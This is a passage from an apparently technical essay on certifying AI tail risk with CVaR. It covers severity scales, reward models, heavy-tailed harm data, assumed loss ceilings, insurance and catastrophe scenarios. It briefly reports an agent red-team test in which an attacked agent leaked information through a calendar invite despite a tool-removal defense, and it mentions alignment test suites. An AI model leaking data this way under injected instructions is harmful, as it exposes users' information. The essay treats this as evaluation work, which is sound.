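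Some evaluations avoid the problem by comparing only severity levels. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* takes the highest severity among the types of risk in an answer, and Owiredu-Ashley reports the most severe action in each run. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, averages two models' ratings from 1 to 10 and sorts the results into four levels. The levels start at 1, 4, 7 and 8.5, so they are not evenly spaced in score.

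The best certificate reports how often outputs reach each level. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting model judges' scores, which includes the full distribution and the share of scores above a range of thresholds. The binomial method can certify each share without assuming anything about the spacing between levels. If none of 1,000 answers scores 5, the true share of 5s is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. A developer who certifies several levels at once has to divide δ among them or use a bound that covers the whole distribution.

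### Scores from reward models

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* also allows the loss to be a negative reward. Developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

A Bradley–Terry reward can be any number, so a loss defined as its negative has no natural upper bound. If two answers' rewards differ by 10, the formula predicts that people will prefer the better one 99.995% of the time. If they differ by 20, it predicts that people will choose the worse one only about twice in a billion choices, and the difference has no upper limit. The paper justifies its theorem's assumption of bounded losses on the ground that ratings are "often designed to be bounded", which is true of human toxicity ratings but not of Bradley–Terry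 rewards.

A developer could bound the loss by capping the negated reward or by mapping it to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. Either step changes the quantity being certified. The logistic function turns rewards of −5 and −10 into losses of 0.993 and 0.99995, so the worst answers get almost the same loss.

Capping the scores would not make their sizes meaningful. The paper notes that rewards capture the order of people's preferences, not their strength. People might almost always choose a polite answer over a slightly rude one, and a rude answer over a death threat. The difference in reward could then be similar in both cases, even though the difference in harm is much larger in the second.

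The zero point of the reward is arbitrary too. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to every reward for that prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The worst 1% across many prompts could then consist mainly of answers to prompts whose constants happen to be low. Measuring each answer's reward relative to that of a refusal of the same prompt would remove the constants and fit the paper's convention that a refusal has a loss of zero, but it would not put an upper bound on the loss.

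### The case for bounded scores

Bounded scores are popular partly because they make systems comparable. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests, to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as concerning behavior. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of Petri's documentation, advises users to keep the rubric fixed and compare runs, because the differences are more informative than the absolute scores.

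That advice works better for comparing two models than for a certificate, which is a claim about an absolute level. By default, Petri also averages the scores when a user repeats a scenario. If one of ten repeats scores 10 and the rest score 1, the recorded result is 1.9. A developer interested in the tail should keep the separate scores or record the highest.

Another reason is that raters can apply a short scale fairly consistently. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that human and model raters agreed most on 0–5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested whether the order of a rubric's levels biases a judge's choice. For five of six judge models, the bias was weakest with three or five levels, rather than two or nine. Raters can also decide whether a piece of bad medical advice might kill someone more easily than they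 can put a dependable dollar value on it.

A good rubric can also reveal harm that a count of successful attacks misses. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defense that removes dangerous tools from an agent. The measured attack success rate fell from 40% to zero, but in one run the agent still leaked information by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, but the severity scale recorded the leak as L4. Three judge models agreed closely on the levels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

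Agreement tends to be weaker where it matters most for tail risk. All three of Owiredu-Ashley's judges scored every L6 run, in which the agent's harmful actions escalated, as only L4. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people and language models rated hateful comments on ten questions. The models' alpha was 0.87 for respect but only 0.55 for genocide, their lowest. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which scores the harm done by AI counselors from 1 to 5, found only fair agreement between its model judge and human annotators on whether a response was harmful at all. Earlier studies cited in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that model judges tend to avoid the ends of a scale. A certificate computed from such scores is valid for the judge's scores, but it can understate the severity a careful human would assign.

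The strongest practical argument for bounded scores is that they lead to usable guarantees. On a scale from 0 to 5, losses missing from a sample of 1,000 can add at most 1.5 to the CVaR at 0.99, and those missing from a sample of 10,000 can add at most 0.15. If the developer measured harm in dollars with a ceiling of $1 billion, losses missing from a sample of 1,000 could add up to $299 million.

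A cap also does little damage when differences between losses above it would not change the decision. A hospital that would withdraw a chatbot for giving life-threatening advice does not need to distinguish between degrees of lethal advice. But it needs to know how often such advice occurs, which is hard to tell from an average score. After 1,000 answers with no score of 5, the developer can certify that at most 0.3% of answers are life-threatening by the judge's standard. If the service gives a million answers a day, about 3,000 of them could still be life-threatening.

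## What it costs to assume a maximum harm

For losses without a built-in scale, such as money or lives, the developer has to choose the ceiling B. Setting B too high keeps the certificate valid but may make the certified bound too large to be useful, while setting it too low may make the certificate false.

### A ceiling that is too high or too low

If B is the assumed maximum loss, the developer needs at least about 300 × B outputs for any valid bound to certify, with 95% confidence, that CVaR at 0.99 is at most 1, even if every loss in the sample is zero.

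| Assumed ceiling B | Harmless outputs needed | Chance that such a sample misses a loss occurring once in 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 97% |
| 100 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 million | practically zero |

If scoring an output costs one cent, the evidence costs about $300 when the assumed maximum harm is 100 and about $3 million when it is a million. A developer therefore has a financial reason to prefer the lower maximum.

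Suppose the developer assumes a ceiling of 100, but one output in 100,000 causes a loss of 1,000,000. CVaR at 0.99 is then at least 1,000. The certificate in the running example is only 37, and 99% of samples of 1,000 outputs do not contain the large loss. More data can make the error worse at first. After 30,000 harmless outputs the certificate falls to 1, although the table shows that a sample of that size still has a 74% chance of missing the large loss.

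With the correct ceiling of 1,000,000, the certificate from the original 1,000 outputs would be about 299,000, a valid bound but roughly 300 times the true CVaR.

If the assumed maximum loss B is too low, the certificate bounds only the loss capped at B. A single observed loss above B would show that B is too low, but if none of 1,000 sampled outputs has a loss above B, we can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of all outputs do.

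### How heavy the tails of real harms are

The danger of a low ceiling depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. If the tail follows a power law with index a, events ten times as large are 10^a times as rare, and the mean is infinite when a is 1 or less. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of this index from many fields.

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index | How many times rarer a tenfold larger loss is |
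|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 0.85 | 7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7–1.2 | 5–16 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 | 4–32 |

Many of these estimates are uncertain. For the banks, the estimated index was below 1 for six of the eight business lines, but significantly below 1 at the 95% level for only two.

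A newer study looks at cyber incidents that hit several organizations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events behind over 5,000 claims. Insurance payments are a poor measure of the damage, because a policy pays nothing below its deductible or above its limit. Henderson and colleagues instead counted the victims of each event, with an adjustment for the number of claims available from each year. The fitted index was 0.74, so a tenfold larger event was about 5.5 times as rare. (They report 1.74, which is the exponent of the density and is always one higher.)

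With an index of 0.74, each tenfold range of event sizes contributes about 1.8 times as much to the average as the tenfold range below it. The average therefore depends mainly on the largest events that can happen, which are missing from the data.

Henderson and colleagues extrapolate to an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data. They estimate that such an event would cost about $200 billion and occur once every 206 years on average. But across 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the estimated waiting time had a standard deviation of 621 years.

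The cyber data do not prove that the mean is infinite. A lognormal distribution, which has finite moments of every order, fitted at least as well as the power law. The index also describes the number of victims, not dollar losses. If the total loss grew only as the 0.7th power of the number of victims, because large incidents cost less per victim, the index for dollars would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean dollar loss would be finite. Henderson and colleagues suggest that people's reactions may also limit the largest events. During the NotPetya attack, for example, companies not yet affected shut down their computers.

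AI incident data are not yet good enough for this kind of estimate. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of 1,498 incidents, but only on a scale from 0 to 5, so the ratings cannot show how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. *RiskNet* (2026) sorts news reports into 54,386 groups, each about one AI incident, and finds a power law with an exponent of 2.53 for the number of reports per group, which measures publicity rather than harm. Among the autonomous-vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", far too few to fit a tail.

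Some researchers rely on expert judgment instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models. Their estimates differed much more for open-ended quantities, including damage, than for probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

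*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting limits on AI misuse in terms of expected harm. It uses public data to calibrate a model for cyberattacks but finds the evidence on biological weapons too limited to give a number.

The evidence that AI harms are heavy-tailed therefore comes mostly from other fields. It seems strongest for harms that AI would cause in ways those fields already study, such as cyberattacks. None of this evidence identifies a maximum loss, and a tail index near or below 1 makes the largest observed loss an especially poor guide to that maximum.

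### Harm has a maximum, but a distant one

Strictly speaking, none of these harms can have an infinite mean. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a company cannot lose more money than exists. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) includes such a limit in its estimate of war deaths.

Their data cover 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled every toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 10% of the people then alive counts as 720 million deaths. For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the fitted tail index was about 0.63. A power law with that index has an infinite mean, even though no scaled toll can exceed 7.2 billion.

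To deal with this, Cirillo and Taleb transform each death toll Y. With L as the smallest toll in the analysis and H as the maximum, they use

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation barely changes death tolls far below H but sends those near H towards infinity. With H = 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million, while 7.1 billion become about 31 billion. The transformed tolls have no maximum, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit the generalized Pareto formula for heavy tails to them. Reversing the transformation then brings every value back below H and makes the mean finite.

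Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data. For conflicts above the threshold, they report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. Their formula gives only about 31 million with the parameters they print, but this is still far above the sample average. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics.

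For an index a below 1 and a distant maximum H, the shadow mean is roughly proportional to H^(1−a). Raising H tenfold therefore multiplies the mean for wars by only about 2.35. In Cirillo and Taleb's check, raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the mean from 36.9 to 40.4 million.

The mean also depends on how the analyst imposes the maximum. A companion paper, *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015), compares its transformation with two alternatives. The first cuts the distribution off at H and rescales what remains. The second moves all the probability above H onto H itself, as a capped loss does. With an index of 0.63 and a distant maximum, the first gives a mean about 30% lower than the transformation does, and the second gives one about 12% higher. The paper claims that the first gives a higher mean than the transformation, but the opposite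 is true for an index below 1. Taleb and Cirillo prefer their transformation because it avoids an abrupt drop in the density at H.

A distribution-free certificate depends on the maximum much more strongly. Suppose losses start at 1 and follow a power law with index 0.74, except that any loss above the maximum counts as the maximum. The next table compares the resulting CVaR with how much the maximum adds to a 95% certificate from 1,000 losses.

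| Maximum loss | CVaR at 0.99 under the power law | Ceiling's contribution to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12,500 | 299,000 |
| 1 billion | 82,700 | 299 million |
| 1 trillion | 506,000 | 299 billion |

The power law gives smaller numbers because it makes losses near the maximum extremely rare, whereas the certificate has to allow for 0.3% of outputs reaching the maximum. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is therefore useful only if the fitted curve continues to hold between the largest observed war and the whole world population. They themselves give a reason to doubt that it does, since a modern war, unlike an ancient one, could spread across the world.

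A developer who measures loss in deaths could safely set B at 8 billion. But after 1,000 harmless outputs, the developer could certify only that CVaR at 0.99 is at most about 2.4 billion deaths. Lowering that bound to one death would take 2.4 trillion harmless outputs, or about 6,600 years of testing at a million outputs a day.

Chen and Wang accept that the world's money is finite, but defend models with an infinite mean because they often fit the observed losses better. They warn that adding a bound to such a model can give "varying or even misleading results". Harm does have a limit, but a limit as large as the world's population or wealth is almost useless to a developer with a sample of a few thousand outputs.

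### The argument over Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about a model's parameters makes the tails of its forecasts heavier, even after the analyst has updated on data. For example, if outcomes are normal but the analyst must estimate their standard deviation from a sample, the usual Bayesian forecast follows a Student's t-distribution. Its tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the center, however large the sample.

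Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from improbable catastrophes is indefinitely large. It requires both a heavy tail and a steep rise in the value of money as people become poorer. In a common economic model, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen tenfold. Suppose the probability that consumption falls by a factor of more than e^y shrinks like 1/y³. A fall below 0.1% of today's level is then about 3.4 times less likely than a fall below 1%, but an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much at 0.1% as at 1%. This pattern continues for deeper falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite.

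A floor under consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends largely on the floor chosen. In the example, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption raises the contribution from outcomes at the floor about 30-fold. According to a summary of Weitzman's paper, this is a problem when prior knowledge does not provide a plausible bound.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but objected that the theorem requires conditions on both uncertainty and preferences that many realistic cases do not meet. In the example above, either a normal tail or an upper limit on the value of an extra dollar would make the expected value finite.

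Nordhaus's objection helps a policy analyst who can defend a thin-tailed distribution or a particular limit. It is less helpful to a developer who wants a certificate, because a sample cannot confirm that the tail is thin. An upper limit on the value of a dollar is itself a ceiling, and the developer would still have to justify its size.

### Ceilings that engineers can enforce

A low maximum loss is more believable when something prevents the system from causing a larger one. For example, a payment service might reject every transfer above $100, whatever the AI agent requests. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, in which a mechanism outside the model must enforce each limit on its authority. Developers can count on a safeguard only if they have evidence that it works.

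The safeguard can still fail. Suppose a developer watches 1,000 ordinary runs and sees no attempt to exceed the $100 limit. The developer then forces 2,995 attempts, and the payment service blocks them all. At most 0.3% of runs include an attempt, and at most 0.1% of attempts succeed, each with 95% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, in which case losses above $100 occur in no more than about three runs per million. If no loss can exceed $1,000,000, these rare losses add at most about $300 to CVaR at 0.99.

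Without the second test, the same potential loss could add about $299,000. The test therefore reduces the larger ceiling's influence about a thousandfold but does not eliminate it. The calculation also assumes that the forced attempts resemble the ones the agent would make on its own.

Adding a second safeguard may help less than the developer expects. Srivastava points out that, without evidence that two controls fail independently, the probability that both fail could be as high as the smaller of their separate failure probabilities. For example, two payment checks that rely on the same faulty database could fail together every time.

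### Ceilings that contracts set

A contract can also set a maximum, but only on what one party has to pay. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million can treat that as its maximum loss on the policy. If an AI failure causes $10 billion of damage, the other $9.7 billion falls on the developer, its customers or the public. A legal cap on the developer's liability would leave any loss above the cap with the victims.

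Even for an insurer, the limit on one contract can understate the total possible loss. Taleb and Cirillo note that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk. A thousand policies with a limit of $10 million each could cost $10 billion if all the customers relied on the same faulty AI model. The losses would also be dependent, so the insurer could not treat them as 1,000 independent observations.

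Insurers are now limiting their exposure to AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes standard policy forms, effective January 2026, that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says policyholders should expect potentially widespread adoption, and mentions a separate "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer Berkley. An expert quoted in Carrier Management (2026) thinks some insurers may instead cover AI risks for an extra premium. EconoFact attributes insurers' caution partly to a lack of reliable data on AI incidents.

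AI companies can buy only a small amount of insurance relative to their possible losses. Semafor reported that OpenAI might have up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than it might have to pay, although the figure was disputed. Anthropic warned in its 2026 filing to go public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no contractual limit on what the company itself pays.

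Under Srivastava's rules, a developer may not record a transfer of risk as a reduction in harm. The distinction also matters when estimating harm from insurance records. Henderson and colleagues think the Marriott and Capital One data breaches probably used up insurance cover of $350 million and $400 million. If so, the insurers would have paid the same amounts however much larger the total losses were.

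### Reporting the certificate as a function of the ceiling

A developer who cannot justify a single value of B can report the certificate as a formula, which in the running example is 7.0 + 0.299B.

The developer can also start from the limit the system has to meet. If CVaR at 0.99 must be at most 50, the certificate meets that limit for any ceiling up to about 143. The developer can then report that the system passes with 95% confidence, provided no output can cause a loss above 143. A regulator who thinks an output could cause a loss of 1,000 can reject the result without redoing the statistical analysis.

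More data makes the condition easier to meet. With 10,000 outputs and the same largest loss of $10, the system would pass for any ceiling up to about $1,345. An engineer may be able to show that a spending control keeps losses below $1,345 even if they cannot show that it keeps them below $143.

This approach works well when people disagree about whether an agent could lose $100 or $1,000. It is much less useful when plausible maximum losses range from $1,000 to $1 billion, because the certificate then ranges from about $306 to about $299 million.

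### Making a separate case about catastrophes

For open-ended harms, it is better to certify a quantile from the sample and argue separately about catastrophes. In the running example, 0.3% of outputs could cause a loss above 10, and the developer needs other evidence about how bad those outputs could be and how often the worst of them would occur.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce some of that evidence. One group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the estimates into a distribution of losses. The scenarios are meant to cover events that have not happened yet, which an analyst using only past losses would give no weight.

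Carpenter and colleagues base their scenarios on a US terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. An AI scenario could similarly specify which systems an agent can access, what it does and how long people take to stop it. They argue that this detail can also correct excessive pessimism, because a vague disaster may look less likely once someone has to describe each step.

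Srivastava is more cautious about probabilities. The R-BED procedure allows a tail measure such as CVaR only when the developer can defend a distribution of losses. Otherwise, the developer describes severe but plausible scenarios, without assigning probabilities, and asks whether the organization could withstand them. If nobody has assessed such a scenario for a serious harm, the question remains unresolved even if the expected loss is low. This seems more honest when experts cannot estimate a probability even roughly, although nobody has yet tested whether R-BED improves decisions.

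If the experts can estimate how likely each scenario is, the developer can add the scenarios to a capped certificate. With a cap of 100, the certified part of CVaR at 0.99 is 37. Suppose the experts expect a loss of a million once in 10 million outputs and a loss of a billion once in a billion outputs. The first scenario adds 10 to CVaR and the second adds 100, for a total of 147. If the second scenario is ten times as likely as the experts think, the total is 1,047.

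The 95% confidence applies only to the 37. The developer should therefore report the two parts separately, along with the assumed probabilities, so that readers can see that most of the total comes from one expert estimate. The scenarios also leave out any catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

The separate case needs more than testing. A possible loss of a million adds no more than 1 to CVaR at 0.99 only if its probability is at most one in 100 million. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300 million outputs without such a loss, as many as a ceiling of a million required. A developer with fewer outputs needs evidence about how the disaster could happen and what would stop it.
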